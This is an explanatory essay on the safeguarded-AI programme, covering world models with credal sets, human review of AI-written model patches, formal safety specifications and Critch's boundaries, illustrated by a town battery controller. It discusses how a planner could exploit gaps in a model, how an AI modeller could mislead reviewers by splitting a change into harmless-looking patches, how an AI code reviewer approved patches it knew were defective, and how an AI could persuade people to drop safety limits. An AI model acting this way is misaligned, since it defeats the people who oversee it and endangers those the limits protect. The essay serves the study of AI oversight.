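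Naming an unknown helps when comparing policies. Policy A's daily risk is between 0.05% and 0.15%, and policy B's is between 0.02% and 0.06%. Because the ranges overlap, the engineers could not tell from them alone that B is safer. But both risks depend on the same unknown chance of a surge, and whatever that chance is, policy A causes two and a half times as many outages as policy B. The software can derive this too if both calculations use the same name for the chance of a surge.

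Liell-Cock and Staton have since turned the idea into a working programming language, IMP, described in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026). Existing languages for discrete probability compile a program into a binary decision diagram, a compact map of its yes-or-no choices, and then add up the weights of the paths that lead to the outcome in question. IMP does the same but can leave the weight of a choice unspecified. The engineers could leave the chance of a surge unspecified, compile the battery model once, and then compute bounds on the probability of an outcome as the chance of a surge varies from 1% to 3%. They could later change the range to 1% to 4% without recompiling. This is progress since 2023, when Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulations. The method is for discrete choices, though, and a grid has many continuous quantities.

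Domain experts would also need software that hides most of the mathematics. Kolly and Segerie cite Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understand the original series of posts on infra-Bayesianism. They were more hopeful about AlgebraicJulia, a software project that tries to combine the flexibility of category theory with an interface for non-mathematicians. Ammann's 2026 reading list includes CatColab, an online environment from the Topos Institute where people build formal models together. She still describes the meta-ontology itself as a goal of her programme. It would include exact definitions of the languages, operations for joining models and a library of results about which joins are safe. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory of tables that most business databases still use.

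### How AI modellers and experts would work together

AI systems would write most of the model. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, these AI modellers read physical quantities from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, correct implausible data, and extract equations from scientific papers, or propose an equation from the data if no paper has a suitable one. They would also discuss each component with human experts. He wants the modellers to be at or near human level, though the systems that search for proofs could be far more capable. This is sensible because a small program can check a proof, but human experts have to review claims that no program can check, such as a claim that heat pumps will double demand in winter.

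In the town, an AI modeller might take the battery's capacity from the manufacturer's data sheet, fit a price model to past records and find that surges occurred on 2% of days. An engineer who knew that hundreds of homes were about to install heat pumps could widen that figure to between 1% and 3%, because the old rate may not last.

Experts often find it hard to state a probability when asked directly. Turan and colleagues suggest using sliders, or a conversation that narrows down the odds at which the expert would bet. An interviewer who wanted a credal set could look for the odds at which the expert becomes willing to bet on a surge and the odds at which she becomes willing to bet against one. The range between them, where she would take neither side, represents her Knightian uncertainty.

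In the roadmap's simplest version, the world model is a council of experts who write down what they think a policy would do, without using a formal language. A language model could then propose how to express their predictions in a standard template and prompt the experts for anything still missing.

To train language models for the full task, Turan and colleagues propose "backward distillation". Researchers start with existing models in a formal language such as PRISM, the program one of the Oxford teams uses to calculate probabilities. A language model summarises each of them in plain English, and the researchers then train the language model to produce the formal version from the summary. Around two years later, in a review he called an informal personal opinion, either Kolly or Segerie thought that language models could more or less do this already and would soon need no special effort.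 A language model trained this way can learn to write PRISM correctly without learning whether its numbers are true. A short summary leaves out most of the numbers, so the language model has to get them elsewhere or make them up.

PRISM's finite states are another obstacle, since modellers have to divide continuous quantities such as temperature into steps. With 100 steps each, three quantities give a million combinations, but ten give 10²⁰, far too many to list. Turan and colleagues report that Dalrymple and three others spent a few days training a program to choose the steps more cleverly, with promising results for few quantities. They did not claim it would work for many.

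An AI system might also learn the model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act and also build a simpler symbolic version that a program can verify. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured how far the simpler version departs from the original. This approach could save experts a great deal of writing, but it is a research agenda and not yet a working system for anything as large as a grid. An agent that learns by acting would also have to act before anyone had a model to verify it with.

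### Would it cost less than a particle collider?

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis requires the model to be feasible, which depends partly on cost. Dalrymple estimated that even the full model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie say AI systems would review about two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. They consider this only a bit harder than writing Microsoft Flight Simulator or The Sims, which language models may soon be able to do quickly.

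Reconciling the papers and filling the gaps between them would probably cost more than reading them. If an expert spent an hour on each, two million papers would take about 1,200 working years to read, which a large international project could afford, and AI systems would be much cheaper. To make the results consistent, someone has to find the small fraction of the roughly two trillion pairs of papers that conflict, and decide which paper in each pair to believe. Someone also has to measure whatever no paper reports. The comparison with video games is weak because a world model has to be right about rare and dangerous conditions, whereas a flight simulator has to be convincing in ordinary ones.

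The model also must not take too much computation to run, because the planner has to train in it. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter doubted that anyone could prove much about the predictions of a model that takes too much computation to run on many inputs. The battery model is an exception, but only because its structure is simple enough for the engineers to bound policy B's risk by checking two values of p, without running the model for every value between. There is no reason to expect such a simple structure in a model that joins chemistry, power stations and epidemics.

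The same commenter thought that manually building a readable infra-Bayesian model that predicts the world well enough was very likely to be "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour, though he allowed that a weaker approach might salvage something. He gave the example of a model that guarantees that a program is safe to run. Such a model must distinguish sound code from code with an undiscovered flaw. If it cannot, the only cautious policy is to run no code at all. To tell them apart, he argued, the model would probably need nearly as much intelligence as the AI system it was supposed to constrain.

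Another participant replied that the model only has to predict the variables that matter for the specification, and only for the actions the AI system can take. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without modelling the people who use it. He suggested that a detailed model of the human body could one day show whether a new chemical is safe to swallow, even if the AI system that designed the chemical knew many things the model left out. The first commenter answered that almost anything in the world can influence the variables that matter, and that conventional tools already handle the exceptions.

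The reply is convincing for narrow specifications, and the body model is a good example of something useful beyond present tools. The reply is much less convincing for Dalrymple's 2022 goal of an AI system that ends the acute risk period. Such a system has to affect laboratories, companies and governments around the world, so the variables that matter for its specification depend on much of human activity. The participant who defended the approach accepted that more ambitious specifications might need more detailed models. Kolly and Segerie found it unclear how much of the biosphere and civilisation the model would have to include.

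An incomplete model becomes more dangerous when a capable planner searches it. If the engineers forget that rapid charging overheats the battery, rapid trading will look profitable in the model with no downside, and the planner will find that strategy. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post argued that this problem applies to the whole proposal, because a system powerful enough to find the policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem about it. Dalrymple expects few such gaps in basic physics, since he thinks existing data can't settle most of the open questions for AI systems any more than for people. This is more plausible for physics than for the behaviour of companies or voters, about which a capable planner could probably infer much that no paper contains.

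### How wide to make the credal set

Modellers can guard against some errors by widening the credal set. The table shows the worst-case chance of an outage on any day under each of the town's policies, depending on which surge probabilities the engineers include in the set.

| Daily chance of a surge | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% only | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 1% to 3% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.015% |
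| 0% to 10% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 0% to 100% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

In the last row, even policy C could leave the hospital without power about twice a year, so a reasonable limit would rule out all three policies. All three look safe in the first row, but if surges actually come on 3% of days, the real risk is three times the guaranteed risk. The town would have to discover this while the policy was running.

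Dalrymple and colleagues place approaches to world modelling on a scale that starts at level 0, with no world model. At level 1, developers use a trained black-box simulator. Level 5, the end of the scale, also has no world model, but the specification must hold in every possible world. A program that sorts a list could meet this requirement because its task does not depend on the outside world, but a battery controller could not, because in some logically possible world selling power always sets fire to the hospital.

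Ordinary probability keeps the worst case from becoming absurd. In principle, the random motion of molecules could make the battery boil by itself. A purely worst-case analysis would have to allow for that, but the physical probability is so small that it is negligible under every member of a sensible credal set. A set can also be wide in ways that do no harm. In the discussion of the paper, the participant who defended the approach noted that someone who picks a building at random has almost no chance of guessing its floor plan but can be nearly certain that it has a roof. In the same way, the members of a credal set can differ on almost everything else as long as they agree about the hospital.

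Widening a range cannot protect against something the modellers never thought of, as Kolly and Segerie acknowledge. Credal sets handle known unknowns, such as a market crash to which nobody can assign a probability, but not unknown unknowns. If nobody in the town has thought of floods, the model will not include them, however much the engineers widen the range for surges.

Statisticians have a partial remedy called ε-contamination. The engineers would assume that their model is right except for a small probability ε that anything may happen. With ε at 0.1% a day, the worst-case risk rises to about 0.16% for policy B and 0.115% for policy C. No policy could then meet a limit below 0.1%, because the allowance for the unknown alone would exceed it. A smaller ε would let policy C pass, but the engineers cannot tell from the town's records how small it should be, since the records contain no examples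 of events that have never happened there.

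## Checking a model too large for one person to read

One engineer could read the town's battery model in an afternoon, but a model that joins a national grid to the weather, factories and epidemics that affect it would be too large for one person to read. AI systems would have written most of it, and people would still have to find its mistakes, because the proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the model is wrong.

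A commenter on the 2022 post objected that people are bad at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple replied that the best formal descriptions may be surprisingly compact, that programmers already review enormous amounts of code, and that AI assistants could help if people use them carefully. He would have preferred AI systems that people could trust without vetting every change to a model, but feared that nobody would build them in time.

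### Small patches and a record of who approved them

Kolly and Segerie expect people to check the world model line by line. To make this manageable, the AI modellers would submit small patches, each of which one expert in the relevant field could fully understand. The patches would go into the version-control system, which Kolly and Segerie compare to Wikipedia's review process and to Git, a program for tracking changes to code.

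Its record of who defers to whom would help people trace mistakes. The hospital's manager can't judge how heat affects a battery, so she might accept whatever the battery engineer approves. If he turns out to be wrong, the town can list every part of the model that people accepted on his word. When experts agree to disagree, the model can sometimes keep both views. If one chemist expects the battery to keep 80% to 85% of its capacity next year and another expects 85% to 90%, the engineers can enter 80% to 90%, and a proof based on that range will hold whichever chemist is right.

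Git is not quite suitable for this because it compares lines of text. If two people edit different lines, Git will usually merge their work even if the edits contradict each other. Kolly and Segerie name two theories that could support a better system. In double-pushout rewriting, an edit to a diagram specifies which pieces to find, which to keep and what should replace the rest, and the software rejects any edit that would leave a wire attached to nothing. Delta lenses keep two descriptions of the same thing consistent by translating an edit to one into an edit to the other. For example, if an engineer changes the hourly demand model, the lens updates the daily summary to match.

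Ammann's 2026 thesis describes similar plans for software that would store models as structured objects instead of text. When two edits conflict, the software would identify the constraint they violate. It could also reject an edit that lacks a required proof, such as one showing that the battery's charge never exceeds its capacity. These features would catch contradictions within the model, but not false assumptions about the town.

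### A faulty patch to the battery model

Suppose an AI modeller adds heatwaves to the battery model. Its patch puts a heatwave on 5% of days and reduces the charge the battery can hold in hot weather. It does not change how surges are modelled, so in the model a surge is as likely on a hot day as on any other. In reality, people turn on their air conditioning when it is hot, and half of all surges happen during heatwaves. If surges happen on 2% of days overall, the chance of one is 20% on a heatwave day and about 1% on other days.

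The average is still within the engineers' range of 1% to 3%. But on a heatwave day, policy B has a 0.4% risk of leaving the hospital without power (2% of 20%), almost seven times the engineers' calculated worst case of 0.06%. The chance of at least one surge in a hot week is 79%, while the model gives at most 19%.

The patch would pass the software's automatic checks because the units match, the probabilities add up to 1, and no edit conflicts with another. The system would then send it to the battery engineer, who knows how heat affects battery capacity and would approve the patch because it describes this correctly. The error is a missing connection between two parts of the model, so there is no faulty line for him to notice.

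A grid engineer would probably have caught it, since she knows how air conditioning affects demand. But the patch does not change the demand model, so a system that chooses reviewers based on which parts changed would not ask her. The system could instead ask experts about every pair of unconnected parts. With 20 parts there are at most 190 pairs, which is feasible, but with 1,000 parts there could be almost 500,000.

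Old records might also reveal the error. Ten years of data would contain about 73 surges. If heatwaves made no difference, about four would fall on heatwave days, but the engineers would find about 36. They would have to count the surges on heatwave days separately, because the total number of surges agrees with the model. Records would not help if the connection were new. For example, the hundreds of homes about to install heat pumps may also use them for cooling, and past records would not show the effect.

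Dalrymple's other safeguard, the AI search for surprising trajectories, should work well for errors that make impossible things possible, such as a battery that gains charge while selling power. It is less reliable here. The search might show the grid engineer a week-long heatwave with no surges. She might find this odd, but about one in five real week-long heatwaves has none, so she could reasonably accept it. She would be more likely to notice the problem in a summary of thousands of simulated weeks, where surges were no more common in hot weather than at other times.

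The model also assigns almost no probability to some realistic trajectories. In a hot week, the true chance of three or more surges is about 15%, but the model puts it below 0.1% even if the engineers use their upper figure of 3% a day. A search for surprising trajectories would probably not produce such a week, because the grid engineer would not find it surprising. To catch this half of the error, experts would have to describe bad weeks they consider plausible and then check what probability the model gives them.

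So the patch might well get through. Catching it depends mostly on someone who understands demand seeing heat and surges side by side.

### The comparison with Google

Dalrymple gave Google's code as a reason for optimism. He said that it is highly reliable and that each of its several billion lines has been reviewed by at least three people, but he gave no source for these figures. If they are roughly right, an organisation can divide up the reading of something too long for any one person to read in full.

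It is less clear how much of the reliability comes from review. Programmers also run their code, test it automatically, release it to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 15% of the changes resulting from code review were functional, such as corrections to logic. The rest improved things like structure and documentation. Review may therefore improve code's readability more than its correctness.

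Testing helps less with a world model than with ordinary software. The model with the heatwave patch runs without crashing and produces believable weather and demand. Programmers testing a function usually know what the answer should be, but modellers have to get it from measurements. Engineers can check a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand a day later. They can't check a forecast for a heatwave in a town full of new heat pumps until the first hot summer, when the controller may already be in charge of the battery. Google can repair most bugs after users report them, whereas OAA requires the model to be good enough before anyone deploys a powerful policy.

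### How well people find errors

The nearest experiments, in software and formal logic, are not very encouraging about people's ability to read formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of rules for a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always stay below this height between these two times". Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers.

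Participants also usually approved the rules, whether the rules were sound or allowed a loss. In a safety review, wrongly approving rules is worse than wrongly rejecting them. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence. Most participants had little relevant training, so professional reviewers might do better, but the formulas had at most 49 symbols and a world model would have vastly more. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things, as almost everything in a world model does.

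Machine-written formal specifications add errors of their own. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that only a third to a half of the syntactically correct specifications from three language models matched their requirements. GPT-5.5 was the best of the three at writing specifications that the software would accept, but only about a third of those matched.

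More careful methods do much better. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, had AI systems translate programming problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and put the results through automatic tests and AI judges. One of the researchers then compared 300 of the translations with the original problems. Together, this review and the team's attempts at proof exposed 14 errors in the specifications:

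- The review alone found nine. In each case the team had already proved that two versions of the specification agreed, but both versions were wrong in the same way.
- Both methods found three.
- Proof attempts alone found two, which the reviewer had missed. In one, the lack of a pair of brackets meant that the formula rejected every possible answer, although it looked right to a reader.

The reviewer therefore caught 12 of the 14 known errors. At the same rates, 10,000 patches to a world model would contain about 470 errors, and review would miss about 70 of them, plus any that neither method could find. The real number would probably be higher, because the reviewer could compare each formula with an exact description of the programming problem, and no such description exists for a town.

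Wang and colleagues also had two experts review 100 of their trained models' specifications that had passed the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, and in all ten the model had left out a restriction on the inputs. These errors are similar to the one in the heatwave patch, where everything written is correct but something is missing.

People seem to be better at judging examples. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a system that shows programmers inputs and outputs and asks whether each is what they wanted. In a trial with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. The user labels example runs as right or wrong, and each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, which can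 quickly narrow down millions of candidates.

These results support Dalrymple's plan to show experts trajectories as well as formulas. But both methods rely on the person knowing the right answer for each example. A programmer usually knows what a function should return, but a grid engineer may know that a simulated week looks odd without knowing whether surges should come on 5% or 20% of hot days.

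### Reviewers who rely on AI systems

Dalrymple warned in 2022 that reading a language model's output can't substitute for understanding the formal model, because the output is often untrue. Even accurate help can mislead by drawing a reviewer's attention away from other problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatic review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged. They found more minor problems but didn't find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. If the battery engineer reads in an AI summary that a patch "adds the effect of heat on capacity", he will presumably check the capacity and not think about demand.

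AI reviewers can also identify a defect and still approve the patch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one configuration of Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. The model may have treated the behaviour as something the task did not require. A person who read only the verdicts would have missed the defects named in those 16 reviews.

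One remedy is to make the assistant wait for questions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment in which one version of an assistant summarised the code before the developer began, while another only answered queries. The researchers designed the second version so that reviewers would examine all the code without unconsciously depending on the AI system's first hints. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but also received faulty and irrelevant ones and took longer to finish.

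Being told that a machine wrote something does not necessarily make people careless. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at code labelled "AI-generated", though they read it no more thoroughly. People had written all of it. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

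Code reviewers have much more to read than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. By June 2026, the rate of comments on changes written with AI had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level, and the rate for other changes to 46%. Better code could explain part of this fall, but changes written with AI were also less likely to receive any review at all, typically by about eight percentage points. OAA would need people to review more closely as AI systems write more.

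### Errors that no single patch contains

Small patches are easier to review, but reviewing them separately can miss errors that appear only when they are combined. Suppose ten patches each lower the upper limit on the chance of a surge by a tenth, citing measures such as better insulation, smart thermostats or a new tariff. Experts approve each patch because it is reasonable by itself, but many of the measures save the same electricity, so the model counts those savings several times. After ten patches, the upper limit has fallen from 3% to about 1%, and the worst-case risk of policy B from 0.06% to about 0.02%. A modeller could also do this deliberately to mislead people.

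Version control is a partial defence because it lets the engineers compare today's model with last year's and judge whether the overall change is believable. They would need to do this regularly for the quantities that matter most to the specification. Corrections can also introduce errors. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits made to bring a specification into line with a program and found that five introduced incorrect claims.

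The mathematics is a further obstacle if, as Kosoy claimed, only three people fully understand infra-Bayesianism. This is less serious for most patches, because an engineer needs only simple arithmetic to review a range of 1% to 3%. But someone still has to confirm that the modelling language handles these ranges the way the engineer expects. A mistake there could affect every part of the model, and few patch reviewers could spot it.

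The language would change much less often than the model, so specialists could study it for years and formally verify the software. The record of deference would also show how much depends on these specialists. If a thousand reviewers all defer to the same three mathematicians, the reviewers' approvals add no independent check of the language.

### ARIA's plans for auditing tools

Ammann recognises in her thesis that better proof tools make this kind of review more important. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, she argues, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit carefully. The part of her programme on human-AI interaction includes auditing tools that would point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Oversight tools would show people where their attention is most needed and let them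 trace the origin of each choice. Monitoring software would compare incoming observations with the model while a policy runs, and could probably flag the heatwave error in the first hot week.

The aim is for a small team to reliably steer and audit a much larger number of AI agents. A tool that found hidden assumptions would help with the heatwave patch if it flagged the link between heat and demand. A tool that directs attention is riskier, because the developers in the 2024 experiment looked mainly where the automatic review pointed them. The thesis does not suggest how to avoid this, and it reports no trials of any of these tools. A useful trial would plant known errors in a model, including missing connections and errors spread over several patches, and count the errors that experts find with and without the tools.

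## Writing down what stakeholders want and what must not happen

Even a well-checked world model only describes what can happen. It does not rank an outage at the hospital as worse than a poor day's trading, so people still have to write down which outcomes they want and which they refuse to risk.

A commenter on the 2022 post asked why stakeholders should specify what they want formally. Nobody has a formal specification in their head, so people would have to judge informally whether one was any good, and the commenter suggested that they could perhaps rely on that judgement alone. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, replied that informal judgement is inconsistent between people, within one person and across situations that ought to count as the same. He compared formal limits to laws, which he thinks have greatly reduced bad things over human history. The comparison is only partly reassuring,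 because judges can interpret a law in cases nobody foresaw, whereas a proof checker applies a specification as written.

### How elicitors work

Dalrymple wants the elicitors to learn people's values mainly through conversation rather than by inferring them from behavior, the approach he associates with Stuart Russell. Conversation leaves a text that people can read and correct. In the 2024 thesis, a language model of roughly human ability turns a group's discussion of risks and benefits into small patches to the specification, which people review as they do patches to the world model.

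In the town, the hospital's manager might begin with "the battery must never leave us without power". An elicitor would ask whether half a second without power counts if the equipment keeps running, and whether an outage in the car park counts. No physical system can guarantee "never", so the elicitor would also ask what probability she would accept. Her answers might produce a draft that limits the daily chance of the supply being off for more than one second.

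Other elicitors would then look for trajectories that satisfy the draft but would appal people. The controller might keep the supply on but let the voltage sag until the scanners fail. Or it might protect the hospital by cutting power to a street where a patient depends on a ventilator at home. The manager would reject both, the elicitors would propose new wording, and the search would start again.

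People should be better at saying what they want and what must not happen than at checking the world model. A grid engineer may not know how often to expect surges in a heatwave, but the manager knows whether she would accept the failure of a patient's ventilator.

However, the search can only find cases that the world model contains. If the model represents each street as a number of kilowatts, no trajectory includes a patient, and cutting off the street looks like a small drop in demand. The conversation may also include nobody who would think of that patient. Dalrymple says there is a substantial risk that specifications will not reflect everyone they affect, so his programme included research on how diverse groups can deliberate about acceptable risks. In a later edition of the thesis, he planned to pay several academic groups to do this research openly.

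### When the world model changes

Wishes refer to things in the world model, so changing the model can change what they mean. Dalrymple calls adapting the wishes to the new model "rebasing", after the Git term for reapplying a set of edits on top of a newer version of the files. Kolly and Segerie expect this to be necessary especially when modellers add new concepts.

Suppose the battery model used to treat the hospital as a single building that either had power or did not, and the modellers now split it into operating theatres, wards and a car park. If software translates the old limit as "some part of the hospital has power", the theatres can lose power as long as the car park has it. If it translates the limit as "every part has power", a blown fuse in the car park counts as a disaster. Both translations fit the old text, so the manager has to choose between them.

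Other changes don't affect the meaning. When the engineers correct the heatwave error, "the hospital loses power" still means what it did before, but its probability changes. The limit can stay as written, but someone has to prove again that the policy meets it.

### Limits that nobody can buy

The procedure divides desiderata into hard limits and wishes. It rejects any policy that breaks a hard limit, whatever its other merits. Wishes, such as more income for residents or less noise from the cooling fan, can be traded against each other, and a bargaining rule later settles the conflicts between them. Kolly and Segerie report that most desiderata would be prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid a catastrophe rather than solve the whole problem of human values. A few would describe the task the AI system is supposed to accomplish.

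It matters which kind the hospital's supply belongs to. Suppose the town put a price of £100,000 on an outage and let the planner weigh it against income. If surges come on 3% of days, policy A causes an outage on 0.15% of days and policy C on 0.015%, a difference worth £135 a day. The planner would choose policy A if it earned over £135 a day more than policy C. A hard limit of 0.1% on the daily chance of an outage would rule out policy A however much it earned.

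Setting a hard limit still involves a compromise, because someone has to pick the number. But stakeholders make that compromise once, openly, before they know which policy it would favor.

### The claim that a few limits are enough

"Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions, and the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is the claim that a modest set of them could make human survival very likely. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple proposes to give humanity more time by specifying the absence of a catastrophe and maybe a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water.

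In the comments on his 2022 post, he describes the target as a property Q, presumably made up of many smaller properties. If Q holds, the most important bad things stay limited and there is some minimum of good things. For example, everyone might keep enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. Q can be conservative, ruling out many harmless futures as long as it also rules out the disastrous ones.

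Dalrymple illustrates how little this requires by comparing it to a rule that keeps sound below 80 decibels. The rule forbids some excellent concerts, and silence satisfies it. But it protects hearing, because scientists know which physical quantity causes damage and a cheap meter can measure it. Nobody has a comparable measure for human survival. Dalrymple's main candidate for one is the idea of a boundary.

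### Boundaries and Markov blankets

Skin, a cell membrane, a garden fence and a national border are all boundaries in this sense. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a general definition that divides the world into four parts at each moment. For a person, they would roughly be:

- The viscera, V: everything inside, including organs and thoughts.
- The active boundary, A: features that the inside mainly controls, such as speech and movement.
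- The passive boundary, P: features that the outside mainly controls, such as what reaches the eyes and ears.
- The environment, E: everything else.

A and P together form an approximate Markov blanket. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Real blankets leak, and Critch measures the inward leak, which he calls infiltration:

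infiltration at time t = I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Here I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much knowing the environment would improve a prediction of a person's next internal state and actions, given the person's present state and what is reaching their senses. If a friend shouts a warning, the sound arrives through the ears, so knowing about the friend adds nothing and infiltration is zero. Knowing that a bullet is about to hit the person, however, improves the prediction a lot. Critch combines these quantities over time, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. He also defines exfiltration, the leak from the person to the environment, which a device that read someone's thoughts would cause.

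Critch adds that the inside and its boundary must together make decisions that keep the system going as a decision-maker. This lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, each acts on its own decision rule, so neither violates the other's boundary.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an online dialogue, Dalrymple makes the same point about surgery. A patient can consent to being cut, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon's blade at the skin. He thinks Critch's "boundary protocols", which would handle consent, are strictly better than his own idea, but he does not see how to fill in the mathematics. This gap is large because much of medicine and ordinary life depends on consent.

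Dalrymple ultimately aims to formalise prohibitions on harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that protecting boundaries would secure much but not all of safety, and that clean water and air would probably need separate limits. Critch speculates that people with different values are more likely to agree on boundaries than on most preferences, because causation and information mean much the same to everyone.

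Dalrymple, quoted by Kolly and Segerie, expects the method to work for preventing deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer. A weapon or a virus enters a person from outside, whereas cancer "takes place inside the Markov Blanket". To remove it, an AI system would have to cross the boundary it was supposed to protect, though doctors could still treat it.

It is also hard to say how much boundary crossing is too much. A commenter on the dialogue asks whether the carbon dioxide in someone's breath violates a bystander's boundary, and how much alcohol one person may serve another. Because some boundaries, such as property, depend on local law, the commenter suggests building systems to respect the boundaries the law already protects. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* proposes a simpler starting point, which is to treat preventing the destruction of boundaries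 as more important than preventing lesser violations. Injecting someone with harmless saline violates a boundary, while injecting poison destroys it. Forbidding only destruction would permit theft, but it might be enough for survival.

### The formula in the 2024 thesis

The example limit in Dalrymple's thesis, on harm that people would have escaped if the controller had done nothing, does not mention boundaries. In full, with slightly simplified notation, it is:

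E over ω ∼ Ω of [ ∃ v ∈ V: Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

- ω is one way for all the unknowns to turn out, such as every surge and every equipment failure. Ω is the distribution from which ω comes. With a credal set, the limit must hold for every distribution in the set.
- S is the place in the world model for whatever is in control. "S ↦ AIController" puts the AI controller there, and "S ↦ DoNothing" puts in a controller that does nothing.
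- WorldModel(…)(ω) is the trajectory that results.
- V is now the set of people whom the limit protects, and v is one of them.
- Harmed(v) is true of a trajectory in which v suffers harm, as the stakeholders have defined it.
- ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- E is the expected value. The statement in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so its expected value is its probability.

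Both halves of the formula concern the same person, so if the controller harms ten people, saving eleven others does not offset that harm. This protects individuals from being sacrificed for a better overall total, but it would also rule out a vaccination programme that saved thousands if it had more than one chance in 10,000 of seriously harming anyone else.

Because the limit is on the chance of "at least one" victim, one victim counts the same as a million. Stakeholders who care about scale would therefore need a separate, lower limit for mass harm. The limit also becomes stricter as the population grows. If it protects a million people who face independent and equal risks, each person's risk must be below about one in ten billion.

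"Harmed" is either true or false, so the formula does not measure whether harm gets worse. If a patient would have suffered a bruise anyway and the controller kills him, the formula does not count his death, because he was harmed in both worlds. Stakeholders can avoid this by writing separate limits for different severities of harm, such as serious injury and death.

The formula depends on what would have happened without the controller, which nobody can observe. Suppose a resident has a 1% chance of harm with the controller and a 1% chance without it. If the same bad luck causes the harm in both cases, the formula gives 0%. If the controller prevents all of that harm but causes harm in a different 1% of cases, the formula gives 1%. Records of how often people are harmed would look the same either way. The result depends on the causal structure of the world model, so the reviewers have to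 check that structure as well as the probabilities.

### Why compare with doing nothing?

In a large city someone comes to harm every day, so without a baseline no controller could keep the chance of harm below 10⁻⁴.

But "nothing" needs a definition, and in the town it means that no controller trades power from the battery. If the town already had a crude trading rule and used that as the baseline, the new controller could leave patients without power and stay within the limit whenever the old rule would have left the same patients without power.

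The baseline can also get worse over time. Suppose that after some good years the hospital comes to depend on the controller, so that switching it off would cause an outage in every surge. The baseline of doing nothing would then include those outages, so the outages the controller itself causes in surges would no longer count against it. The town could keep using the hospital as it was before the first deployment as the baseline, but that comparison would become more hypothetical every year.

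### Two limits for the battery

The town's stakeholders agree on two hard limits:

1. On any day, the chance that the hospital loses power because of the controller is at most 0.1%.
2. Over a whole deployment, the chance that this happens at least once is at most 1%.

Both must hold for every surge probability from 1% to 3%. "Because of the controller" means that the hospital loses power with the controller and would have kept power without it.

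With only the daily limit, a policy could use the full 0.1% every day. It would then exceed the 1% deployment limit on the eleventh day and have about a 3% chance of causing an outage within 30 days. The daily limit is still needed because a controller could otherwise concentrate the entire 1% on one day, perhaps the day with the highest power prices, when the hospital may also be full.

### Manipulation and dependence

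Some serious harms don't violate any boundary in Critch's sense. For example, an AI system could persuade the town's residents to abolish the hospital's limits with zero infiltration, because words reach people through their eyes and ears, where a boundary is supposed to let things in.

Critch's reply, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), is that an AI system should not interfere with people's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that reduces their ability to decide whether to correct it. This is a good rule, but applying it takes more than measuring the flow of information, because someone has to say which influences on perception reduce autonomy and which are ordinary conversation. A proposal in *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* avoids this question by rejecting any action that human-level supervisory AI systems could interpret as a meaningful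 message. A battery controller could work under that restriction, but an elicitor could not, because its job is to talk to people about what they want. The elicitor could also influence them before there was any policy to check.

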